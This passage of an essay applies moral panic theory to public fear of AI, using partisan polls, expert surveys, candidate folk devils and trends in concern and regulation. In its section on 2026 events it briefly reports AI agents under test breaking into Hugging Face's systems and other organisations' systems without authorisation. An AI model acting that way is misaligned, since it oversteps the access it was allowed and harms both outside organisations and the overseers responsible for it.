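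Other polls show wider gaps. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals with conservatives, and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked employed people whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Common Dreams reports an Associated Press poll on the environment and data centres.

| Concern or demand | Democrats or the left | Republicans or the right | Reported by |
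|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | The Blaze |
| Worry about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry about losing one's own job or hours | 50% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| High concern about AI's effect on the environment | About 67% | About 40% | Common Dreams |
| Pause in developing more advanced AI | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
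| Limits on new data centres | About 60% | About 60% | Common Dreams |

Of the concerns about AI, its environmental impact divides Americans most by party, but limits on data centres hardly divide them at all. Republicans who want limits must often have other reasons, and the Associated Press found that people in both parties worry about local water supplies and electricity prices. How partisan the concern appears therefore depends on whether researchers ask about "the environmental impact of AI" or about a particular data centre.

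The gap between liberals and conservatives in worry about extinction appears to be new. YouGov found in 2023 that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. The conservative figure has barely changed since, while the liberal figure has risen by 19 points. In France, opinion differs less by party. Support for a pause ranged from 55.8% among voters for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire to 48.4% among voters for the far-right Rassemblement national, with supporters of the centrist Ensemble in between.

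Americans agree much less about whether building AI is wrong in itself. In a survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and only 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. This matters for a theory of moral panics because most people can think a technology is dangerous without thinking its makers are doing something immoral.

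### What specialists believe

The best-known survey of specialists comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues there surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 5%, and a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to about 16%.

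Other respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. If the two groups held similar and consistent views, the narrower question should have produced the lower number, since the broader one covers loss of control and every other cause. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. Even people who work with probabilities professionally do not seem to have a fixed number in mind, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 5%.

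The researchers also disagreed widely. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many evidently believed that AI would probably turn out well but had a real chance of ending in catastrophe.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. The results overstate the concern if worried researchers were more likely to respond, and understate it if researchers stayed away because they feared their employers' reactions. People who are good at training models also aren't necessarily good at predicting the future.

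Hilliard (2024) cites lower estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. AI experts put it at 3%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', so the estimate depends at least as much on which specialists are asked as on how the question is worded. All these estimates predate the incidents of 2026.

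AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effect. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults.

The specialists who make the news are not a random sample. Clubic reports that more than 1,200 employees of the big American AI laboratories signed the July 2026 letter calling for a slower pace, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined to sign. LBC quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That is twice the median in AI Impacts' broader question, over a much shorter period. A newspaper reader could easily mistake Hubinger's view for the normal one among researchers, when it is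 towards the alarmed end.

### The people who reject the alarm

Alarm about AI faces plenty of organised opposition, which counts against consensus. The most powerful opponent is Donald Trump, who called the risk of extinction a "hoax" on his social network on 14 September 2026, while Public First was still collecting answers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, instead supported a slower pace. She told the European Parliament that if those who develop the technology were clear about it, politicians should be too. The two leaders' statements are far from the near-identical official language in Hall's definition.

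Mistral AI, the leading French developer, objects to a pause on different grounds. It accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Mistral has an interest in saying this, since it is a smaller company that would have to comply with the rules. Some of the French public shares its suspicion. In the Public First poll, 25.4% thought that laboratory employees who warned of extinction were doing so as marketing, while 49.2% thought they were sincere.

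Some opponents use the sociologists' vocabulary. Hammer (2026), an American conservative columnist, compares fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and to Covid restrictions in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*. He praises Trump for resisting a "baseless moral panic". His evidence is mostly that alarm has grown fast and that majorities have been wrong before. Both points are true, but a majority's past mistakes do not show that it is wrong about AI.

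Hilliard and two co-authors write of "mass hysteria" and count the tens of thousands of signatures on the 2023 pause letter among its results. They blame films, sensational coverage and a lack of education about what AI can do. This explanation fits people who learned about AI from films such as *I, Robot* better than it fits AI researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. The paper also recommends safeguards and risk management, and Hilliard and one of her co-authors work at Holistic AI, a company in that business. They therefore agree with the signatories that precautions are needed, but disagree about the size and kind of danger.

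These critics give different accounts. Trump denies the danger, Mistral questions the motives of those who announce it, and Hilliard thinks it is small. LeCun has other objections to the idea of extinction. Their views have a sizeable audience. Across the countries surveyed, between 22% and 33% of people see little or no risk, compared with an average of 12% who think destruction is almost certain. If a sizeable segment is enough for consensus, there is also a consensus that AI poses little or no risk.

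### A panic or a culture war

Garland thinks that consensual moral panics, in which nearly everyone with a public voice condemns the same people, have become rarer since Cohen studied Clacton. In the early 1960s, a fairly cohesive establishment and a few news outlets could give the impression that all of society agreed. There are now many more outlets, and alarm can meet organised resistance from experts who challenge its claims and activists who speak for the accused.

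A consensual panic sets society against a deviant group with little power to reply, which Garland calls a vertical relation. The relation is more horizontal in a culture war, where social groups of comparable strength fight over whose way of life deserves respect. The accused do not have to accept the label or change their behaviour, and may be as outraged as their accusers. Garland mentions conflicts over gay marriage, illegal immigration and wearing the hijab in schools. Some of these began as panics and became culture wars once the targets could defend themselves.

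Fear of losing control of AI doesn't fit either of these exactly. AI companies are rich and have access to presidents, unlike a few hundred teenagers on a beach, so the vertical relation is missing. The two sides also don't correspond to two ways of life. Common Dreams describes a forum in Washington in September 2026 at which Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon both called for a tougher response. Some of the people being accused, including Amodei, are making the same accusations themselves. Voters don't see AI as either party's issue. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in Democrats or Republicans to manage it.

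That could change. YouGov's figures show a growing gap between liberals and conservatives, and the president calls the danger a hoax, both of which one would expect early in a culture war. If Republican voters start to treat indifference to extinction as a sign of loyalty, polls about AI will measure party identity more than opinions about AI.

In the United States, concern about AI's effect on the environment has already become the most partisan, with a gap of about 27 points between the parties. Concern about jobs also divides the parties, although Fortune describes it as bipartisan, and an employee who fears for her wages has a material dispute with her employer however she votes. Opposition to data centres is broadly shared, as in a consensual panic, but its targets are not powerless, since a town council faces some of the largest companies in the world.

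The worry about children comes closest to a consensual panic. Hammer, who dismisses most fears about AI, says that models should not tell a troubled teenage girl how to harm herself, and politicians are unlikely to campaign for the opposite view. One columnist's concession is weak evidence, and a poll about chatbots and children among parents who support different parties would be better. People who agree about the harm can still disagree about who is responsible. Some parents might blame the company that made the chatbot, while others might blame the school that allowed it or the friend who recommended it.

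## Who is cast as the folk devil

Moral panic theory normally requires a folk devil, and parents who cannot agree on whom to blame when a chatbot harms a child do not have one. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. He was replying to critics who had taken Cohen's loose comparison between moral panics and disasters too literally. An earthquake may have villains, such as officials who give no warning or outsiders who rob the victims, but they did not cause it and are never the public's only worry. A drug scare, by contrast, is about somebody's conduct from the start. Goode counts dealers, hippies and Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted LSD, as folk devils in the scare over that drug, and he thinks they gave the stories a moral charge that reports of salmonella or bird flu lack.

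Fear of AI could resemble either fear of an earthquake or a drug scare, depending on whether people blame somebody and what they accuse that person of.

### What makes a folk devil

Accounts of folk devils usually describe an identifiable group of people whom others blame for doing wrong, which goes further than expecting harm from them. The group is usually weak, and Garland lists the existence of marginalised outsiders among the conditions that help start a panic. Journalists and politicians reduce the group's members to a stereotype.

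The remaining property is psychological. Garland argues that accusers pick a group onto which they can project their own guilt or mixed feelings. For example, he connects the intensity of the recurring panic about paedophiles with unconscious guilt about neglectful parenting and ambivalence about a sexualised culture. Because unconscious guilt is easier to allege than to demonstrate, a more usable test is whether the accusers themselves do, encourage or profit from what they condemn.

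In a chapter of *Modern Folk Devils* (edited by Frederiksen and Knudsen, 2021), the sociologist Elias le Grand separates figures from social types. A figure is a recognisable character in everyday talk, such as the hipster. The folk devil is a social type, a position in which people may or may not place that figure. "Doomers" and "tech bros" are certainly figures, but showing that either is a folk devil takes more evidence than the nickname.

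### The machines

AI systems already have a folk devil's stereotyped image, the killer robot on protesters' posters, but they are not people. Luccioni and LaCroix say that alarm about AI differs from earlier panics because it targets a fictional, superhuman version of commercial software instead of a marginalised human group. Folk devils are also blamed, whereas someone can be terrified of a machine, as of a flood, without thinking it wicked. Even fear about AI is often fear of people, since more Americans in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting by themselves.

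The vandals who attacked the Mila institute in Montréal and the data centre in Amsterdam damaged property, presumably to send a message to its owners. Luccioni and LaCroix note that the media sometimes described such damage as "physical violence", which makes the protesters sound more dangerous than they were. By 2026, some people had also become targets of the hostility.

### The fire at Sam Altman's gate

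At about 3.40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the metal gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Guards put out the fire, and police later detained a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building (Thubron, *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026), so politics may not fully explain his motives.

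The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an online essay in which the man argued that advanced civilisations tend to destroy less advanced ones. He then blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for the decision to build AI anyway, which shows how a fear of extinction can turn into blame for particular people. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* reports that investigators found a document that set out a plan to kill Altman and listed other senior AI figures. The list suggests hostility to a category of people, not only to Altman.

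Other incidents from the same month are weaker evidence. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that does not establish a motive related to AI. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He said he wanted to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. It was bound to look like part of a pattern because it came five days after the fire. Ellis and colleagues also report a threat against the children of Anthropic's employees from a man who accused the company of theft. The threat was plainly hostile, but his grievance was not about extinction.

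Altman may also attract anger simply because he is a rich and famous executive. The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house* discusses the attack alongside the killing in late 2024 of Brian Thompson, who headed the health insurer UnitedHealthcare and had nothing to do with building AI. It cites experts who think people increasingly direct their anger about inequality and health care at individuals who represent corporate power.

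Violence by a few people does not show what the public thinks of those who build AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But people can distrust an airline without regarding its managers as enemies of society. Americans in the Wisconsin survey were divided over whether building AI is wrong in itself, so many people probably doubt the companies' competence or restraint without considering them wicked.

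Police and magistrates in Cohen's study acted against the folk devils in 1964, whereas the authorities in 2026 acted on Altman's behalf by prosecuting the man accused of attacking him. Altman could also answer in public at once, and he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but that "incendiary" rhetoric about him and his industry might be making violence more likely.

### "Doomers"

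The folk devils in Altman's complaint would be the people who warn about AI. *The Decoder* at first reported that the suspect was likely a follower of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been one of its activists. It said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and that a moderator had warned him about one of them.

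Thirty-four messages in two years is a slight connection, though a news reader could easily conclude that the movement had produced an attacker. Critics can still fairly ask whether talk of imminent extinction might push an unstable person towards violence. PauseAI answers that people are more likely to act alone when they have no peaceful outlet for their fears. One case is not enough to show which effect is larger.

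Hostility to the campaigners predates the attack. Andreessen called the movement concerned with AI risk a cult in a 2023 essay, and Sacks made his accusation against Anthropic in 2025. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for a small campaign group called Encode, disclosed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that it wanted to find out whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics. Subpoenas are ordinary in lawsuits, but receiving one from a very large company is intimidating for a very small organisation.

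In these attacks, the "doomer" is stereotyped as hysterical or fanatical, and sometimes as a front for a rich man. Real campaigners range from unpaid volunteers to the Future of Life Institute, which has a cryptocurrency fortune, and support from Hinton and Bengio gives them great prestige. They therefore look like folk devils to one faction, mainly technology investors and politicians who favour light regulation. Members of the public who share the campaigners' fears have little reason to join the attacks.

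### China

Luccioni and LaCroix link the fear of China to American companies' demands for capital and energy. They quote a commentator who wants politicians to ask whether a world led by American AI would be safer than one led by Chinese AI, instead of asking how to limit the risks. An American company that casts China as the reckless one can treat its own haste as a precaution. That would be projection only if the Chinese threat were invented or inflated, but competition between the two countries is real.

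In January 2025, official suspicion led Texas Governor Greg Abbott to ban the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from state devices, shortly after the company released a model that rivalled leading American ones. Worries about where a foreign company stores government data can justify such a ban without relying on a stereotype.

China's government is an unusual folk devil because it is among the most powerful in the world and out of reach of American police. People of Chinese origin who live in the United States are much easier to reach. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that stories about the Chinese threat intersect with anti-Asian racism, though they offer little evidence about AI in particular. In an earlier case of the kind they have in mind, American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing ties to China in January 2021,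 then dropped the case a year later. If fear of Chinese AI produces folk devils of the classic kind, they will probably be researchers and students in Chen's position.

### Accused students and writers

People suspected of using AI come closest to the folk devils of Cohen's study. Luccioni and LaCroix recall that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led people to declare an existential crisis for academic integrity. They object to treating the misconduct that followed as a sign of moral decay among students. They argue that universities put students in a double bind by promoting AI in publicity and courses while punishing students who use it in coursework.

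This is better evidence for Garland's idea of the folk devil as a screen than most studies of moral panics can offer, because the mixed feelings appear in the universities' own policies and researchers don't have to infer unconscious ones. But a teacher can consistently allow calculators in one exam and forbid them in another, so students are in a bind only where a university's rules are too vague for them to tell which uses of AI are cheating.

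The stereotype is also a poor guide to what students think. Luccioni and LaCroix report that students have been booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. Some of the students under suspicion evidently dislike AI as much as their accusers do.

Writers face similar suspicion from readers who look for signs of AI use in their work. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, accusations of using AI have lost authors book deals, places on prize lists and jobs. The accusations fall disproportionately on Black and other non-white authors, and newcomers are especially exposed because they have no established style to point to. Luccioni and LaCroix draw on press reports and do not estimate how many accusations are false.

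Suspicion of using AI falls unevenly on writers, and detection software makes this easier to measure. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and constructions. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was so inaccurate, though later detectors may do better.

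When most students are honest, even a fairly good AI detector wrongly flags many of them. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector flags 80 of those and 5% of the 900 honest ones. Of the 125 students flagged, 45 (36%) are innocent. If the 900 honest students were all second-language writers and the detector flagged 61% of them, 549 of the 629 students flagged (87%) would be innocent. A lecturer who treated a flag as proof would then mostly be punishing honest students for the way they write English.

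The underlying worry has some basis. Some students do cheat, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that 35% of new websites contain text that AI wrote or helped to write. The young people at Clacton had also done some fighting. Accused students resemble them because an institution with power over their future can treat them as examples of a type, on evidence that shows little about what each of them did.

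| Candidate | Identifiable human group? | Blamed for wrongdoing? | Weak? | Stereotype | Screen for the accusers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | No | For harm, but hardly for guilt | Does not apply | Killer robot | Perhaps, for their makers' responsibility |
| AI companies and their heads | Yes | By part of the public | No | Reckless billionaire | Possible for people who use their products, but untested |
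| Students and writers suspected of using AI | Yes | Yes | Usually | Lazy cheat or fake author | Yes, where universities promote what they punish |
| AI safety campaigners | Yes, loosely | By one faction | Some are | Hysterical "doomer" | Possible for executives who issue similar warnings |
| China | A state, and by association people of Chinese origin | Yes | The state no, individuals often | Ruthless rival | Plausible, for American companies' own haste |

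### Must a folk devil be weak, or human?

On one reading of the table, the fear of losing control of AI has no weak human target, so it fails the hostility criterion. On Goode's account, it is therefore not a moral panic, even if the public overestimates the danger.

The other reading defines a folk devil more loosely. Frederiksen and Knudsen include technocrats, right-wing politicians and sugary food among the cases in their collection, and they allow that a folk devil may be a phenomenon or may exist only as a potential threat. Cohen gave this wider use some support. Frederiksen and Knudsen report that his list of seven familiar objects of moral panic includes exposure to popular media alongside welfare cheats and refugees.

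Weak people have also cast strong ones as devils. The anthropologist Mary Weismantel studied South American stories about the *pishtaco*, a white stranger who kills Indians to sell their body fat. In the 1960s he rode a horse, and in a later version he drives an SUV. She finds that he is horrifying because he profits from people who have almost nothing to spare. An illustrator who believes an AI company has taken her drawings to build the product that replaces her might see the company in a similar way.

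Whether a folk devil can be powerful is a separate question from whether it must be human. Powerful people can reasonably count as folk devils. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's hostility criterion requires a category of people whom others hold responsible, but they need not be poor or obscure; Leary, for example, was famous. Including executives does weaken one reason for studying folk devils, which was to protect people who could not protect themselves. Altman has guards and lawyers, although the fire at his gate shows that hostility can still be dangerous to wealthy people.

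Counting machines as folk devils would make moral panic theory much less useful. Sugar cannot do wrong, so a moral panic about it needs somebody to condemn, such as a manufacturer who sells it or a parent who serves it. If software could be a folk devil without such a person, so could a virus, and Goode's distinction between moral panics and disasters would disappear. Anything people fear could then count as a folk devil, and the theory could no longer be used to identify the fears that involve moral condemnation.

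Fear of losing control of AI meets the hostility criterion only when people blame somebody for creating the danger. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the pause letter and the suspect's essay all concern AI that could overpower humanity. The statement blamed nobody, the pause letter criticized unelected technology leaders, and only the essay clearly treated AI's builders as villains.

Even those who blame somebody disagree about who is at fault. Critics accuse the companies, the companies point to China or to inflammatory critics, and investors accuse the campaigners. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar expects blame for technological hazards to shift in this way. This disagreement does not fit the pattern at Clacton, where nearly every editor and magistrate condemned the same young people.

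### Folk devils who answer back

McRobbie and Thornton argued in 1995 that folk devils had become less marginal than in Cohen's day. The newspapers that condemn them may also publish articulate defences of them, so the accusers may lose the resulting argument.

Le Grand's chapter gives the example of the twins Alan and Gary Keery, who opened a café selling breakfast cereals in December 2014 on Brick Lane, in one of London's poorest boroughs. A television reporter asked Gary Keery whether local people could afford £3.20 for a bowl. He admitted that the poor probably could not, and asked to stop the interview. The press mocked the twins as hipsters pricing out their neighbours. Keery then published an open letter saying that he came from one of the most deprived parts of Belfast and was creating jobs. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, defended the twins as "wealth creators". Customers queued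 into the street, and the twins opened a second branch the next year.

Their recovery depended on a good argument, but also on having a business to promote, a mayor on their side, and the ability to present themselves as respectable, hard-working citizens. AI executives have all those advantages on a much larger scale, along with lobbyists and campaign money. The better-known safety campaigners can also get a hearing, and PauseAI got its side of the story into the coverage of the attack within two days.

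A student whose lecturer suspects her of using a chatbot is in a weaker position. She may be able to appeal, and she can show earlier drafts if she kept them, but she has to prove that she did not use one. Better technology may not help her much. Since August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers to mark what their systems generate, but Luccioni and LaCroix report that OpenAI and Anthropic open their detection tools only to approved researchers and to organisations such as regulators, media companies and the police. Even if she could check her essay with one of those tools and it found no mark, her lecturer could reply that she had used a different chatbot.

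## Whether concern about AI rises and falls like a panic

Moral panic theory expects public alarm to pass quickly. Simply Psychology's *Moral Panic* quotes Cohen's description of panics as "self-limiting, temporary and spasmodic". Goode likewise describes people denouncing their targets, demanding action and soon turning to other issues. The theory does allow some effects to outlast the alarm. For example, a lecturer may keep suspecting students of using chatbots long after newspapers have lost interest in the subject.

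Volatility, the sudden rise and fall of concern, should be the easiest of the five criteria to check because it requires only repeated measurements of concern, with no estimate of the danger. For AI, the best available measurements show a steep rise in 2023 and no overall fall by the summer of 2026.

### Panics that end and laws that stay

The British panic over mugging lasted 13 months, which makes it a convenient comparison. The hunt for homosexual men in Boise lasted about as long, from November 1955 to January 1957.

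Goode and Ben-Yehuda apply volatility to a single episode, and the issue behind it may come back. Their example is forced prostitution. Early in the twentieth century, American newspapers ran stories about Asian conspirators who kidnapped young white women, and in 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which made it a crime to help or entice women across state lines for prostitution. Goode and Ben-Yehuda write that nobody documented a single such kidnapping during the scare, yet the act is still in force. Similar claims returned around 2000, when officials spoke of 50,000 victims entering the country each year. Congress passed another law, and the government paid organisations to look for victims, including one in Dallas that found three in a year.

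Critcher explains that Goode and Ben-Yehuda expect a panic to leave an institutional legacy of laws, agencies and professions, and a lasting change in what people consider acceptable. Both can easily outlast the alarm. A new agency has staff and a budget, and abolishing it takes a campaign, whereas newspaper readers can simply lose interest. The British furor over horror comics died down within a few years of the 1955 act that restricted them.

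Allowing for recurrence and legacy makes the volatility criterion hard to fail. Garland counts both a short scare about freeway shootings in Los Angeles and the European witch craze of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as moral panics. If a panic can last two centuries, no amount of persistence rules one out. Volatility is a real test only if the analyst chooses a time limit beforehand. A limit of 13 months is arbitrary, but it at least comes from a standard case.

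### The same question since 2022

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for all adults, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks them down by age. Pew described AI slightly differently in the first survey, so the wording is identical only from December 2022 onward.

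| Survey | Events around that time | More concerned, all adults | Under 30 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | A year before ChatGPT | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT about two weeks old | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement that spring | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act comes into force | 51% | 39% | 56% |
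| June 2025 | Five months after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | Two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Concern rose by 14 points in under eight months and then stayed near that level. If it had followed the course of the mugging panic, starting with the pause letter of March 2023, it would have been over by about April 2024. In August 2024 it was one point below its peak, and its lowest reading since then, 50%, is 12 points above the level of December 2022. The share of people who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10% as concern rose, and it has not recovered.

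Overall concern has stayed flat, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 13 points since 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64 it has fallen by 12 points, reversing three quarters of their increase between 2022 and 2023. Samples of a single age group are small, so a change of a few points means little, but this group's figure fell in three consecutive surveys. Concern has therefore behaved most like a panic among people aged 50 to 64, although even their decline has taken three years.

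Critcher lists four things that end panics. Newer and more dramatic problems may displace them, a law may resolve the problem or seem to, control measures may reduce the symptoms, and critics may discredit the people who raised the alarm. All four have happened to some extent with AI, including several laws and a president who calls the danger a hoax. But new models keep giving journalists reasons to return to the subject, which makes AI harder to displace than a wave of street robberies.

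Worries about AI have different histories, as far as anyone has measured them. Worry about job losses is still growing. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. YouGov compared liberals and conservatives only in 2023 and 2026, so its results cannot show whether worry about AI ending humanity dipped in between. Worry about chatbots and children needs its own repeated survey question, because a question about AI in daily life combines it with other worries.

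Opposition to data centres is too recent to show a trend, and an election campaign intensified it in the autumn of 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, less than two weeks before the vote of 3 November, AI and data centres had become important issues in close races in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the White House over them. Candidates will have less reason to talk about data centres after the vote, so a fall in news coverage that winter would reflect the end of the campaign more than any change in whether residents minded the noise or the electricity bills.

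### What an annual poll can miss

The Pew series may be unable to detect a panic. Since 2023 its surveys have been ten to twelve months apart, so most of an episode like the mugging scare could fall between two of them. The series has no survey from the spring of 2023, so it would have missed a rise in concern to 60% in the week of the extinction statement if concern had then dropped to 52% by August.

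What a poll asks matters as much as when it is taken. In the American drug scare, the share of people who named drugs as the country's top problem fell from 64% to 10% in eleven months. Many of those who changed their answer probably still thought crack was harmful but had found something more urgent to worry about, as Iraq invaded Kuwait in the month of the last poll. Pew's respondents do not have to rank AI against a war or the price of food, so they can keep giving the same answer even as they think about AI less.

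In the late spring of 2026, The Argument's poll asked a question closer to the one about drugs, and only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. By that measure, concern about AI had not yet erupted suddenly, as volatility requires. Until that summer, it looked like a common, durable and mostly low-priority worry, a pattern that moral panic theory was not built to explain.

Weekly counts of headlines or internet searches would show a short spike. They are also closer to the evidence for the mugging panic, whose peak Critcher dates by coverage. But they measure all interest in AI, not only concern. Someone who searches for "AI" may be afraid of it or may want help with a job application, and a product launch can get as much coverage as a warning.

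### Escaped agents, paused training and public opinion

Events in the second half of 2026 are a better test of whether concern follows what AI systems do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of outside organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused part of its training in August. In September, after further incidents, it paused more work on its most capable models and shelved a planned release. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier tests and training. The heads of both companies called for a slower pace that month.

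Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, about two weeks before the first of these incidents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll of 18 to 21 September, describes an increase in its headline. The increase is consistent with people responding to events, but the poll came after both the hacking incidents and the warnings from Amodei and other executives, so it cannot show which of them alarmed people. A survey in August, after the first incidents became public but before the September warnings, would have been more useful than several in late September.

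The same poll suggests that events were not the whole explanation. It found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, though both groups had lived through the same events in July. They listened to different people, and Republicans had just heard their president dismiss the danger.

Polls found concern still widespread in October. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports on 8 October that 64% of Americans held that view. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society. Neither report gives an earlier figure for comparison, so these results don't show whether concern was rising or falling. Comparing polls that asked different questions could suggest a false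 trend. In mid-September 37% of Americans told Public First that there was at least a significant risk of AI destroying humanity, and in October 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction. The difference could come entirely from the wording.

The October poll suggests that people may have been paying attention to what had happened. Asked about several possible consequences of AI, 73% saw a high risk that it would hack into secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. AI agents had already shown they could do the hacking that worried the most people. But people have worried about hackers for decades, and without responses to the same question from before July, it is unclear whether recent events increased that concern.

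In the earlier period, concern and capability did not rise together. Pew's survey of December 2022 found almost no change two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The big increase came in the following months, when millions of people tried chatbots and read warnings from the people who had invented the underlying methods. Models then improved greatly for three years, while the share of people more concerned than excited stayed within two points of 52%. One explanation is that people react to a technology when it first enters their lives and take little notice of later improvements. Another is that the question does not measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have chosen the same answer both times.

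None of this could settle whether the concern is a panic, even with monthly data, because attention to real hazards also fades. People who live beside a river worry after a flood and worry less five years later, though the river is no safer. If Pew's figure dropped to 40% in 2028, an analyst would still have to find out whether AI had become less dangerous, people had grown used to it, or they had stopped believing false claims. Lasting concern does not prove the danger is real either, since Europeans feared witches for generations. The long plateau is evidence against volatility, which is one part of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's definition, but four and a half years of data cannot rule out a slow decline that has yet to begin.

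### A legacy weaker than the concern

Jennings et al. (2017) ask how moral panics around particular events lead to periods of rapid policy change. They start from the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays stable for long periods and then shifts quickly, partly because a settled group loses its control over an issue, known as a "policy monopoly". A surge of worry may therefore change little if that group keeps control.

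Governments and companies created a good deal in the two years after ChatGPT, and some of it has since been undone.

| Measure | Introduced | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| American AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| President Biden's order, which made developers of the most powerful models report safety tests | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
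| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Company safety frameworks, beginning with Anthropic's | From September 2023 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate in February 2026 |
| California's law on frontier AI | Signed September 2025 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier AI | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
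| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Voluntary |

Renaming an institute does not by itself weaken it, and the British one still tests leading models before release. But revoking Biden's order removed a legal duty. The accord of September 2026, which Trump called a "constitution" according to The Pulse of NH, leaves the companies to police themselves, so the government responded to the year's most alarming incidents without creating any new legal obligation.

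Usually the alarm fades and the law remains, as happened with the white slavery scare and the Mann Act. The reverse happened with AI after 2023, when concern held steady while the American government withdrew its main measure and the EU delayed part of its own. Critics who think a passing fright has left the industry with permanent rules have the timing wrong so far, at least in Washington. California and New York fit their argument better, though both states legislated more than two years after the jump in concern, when the public was no more worried than in 2023.

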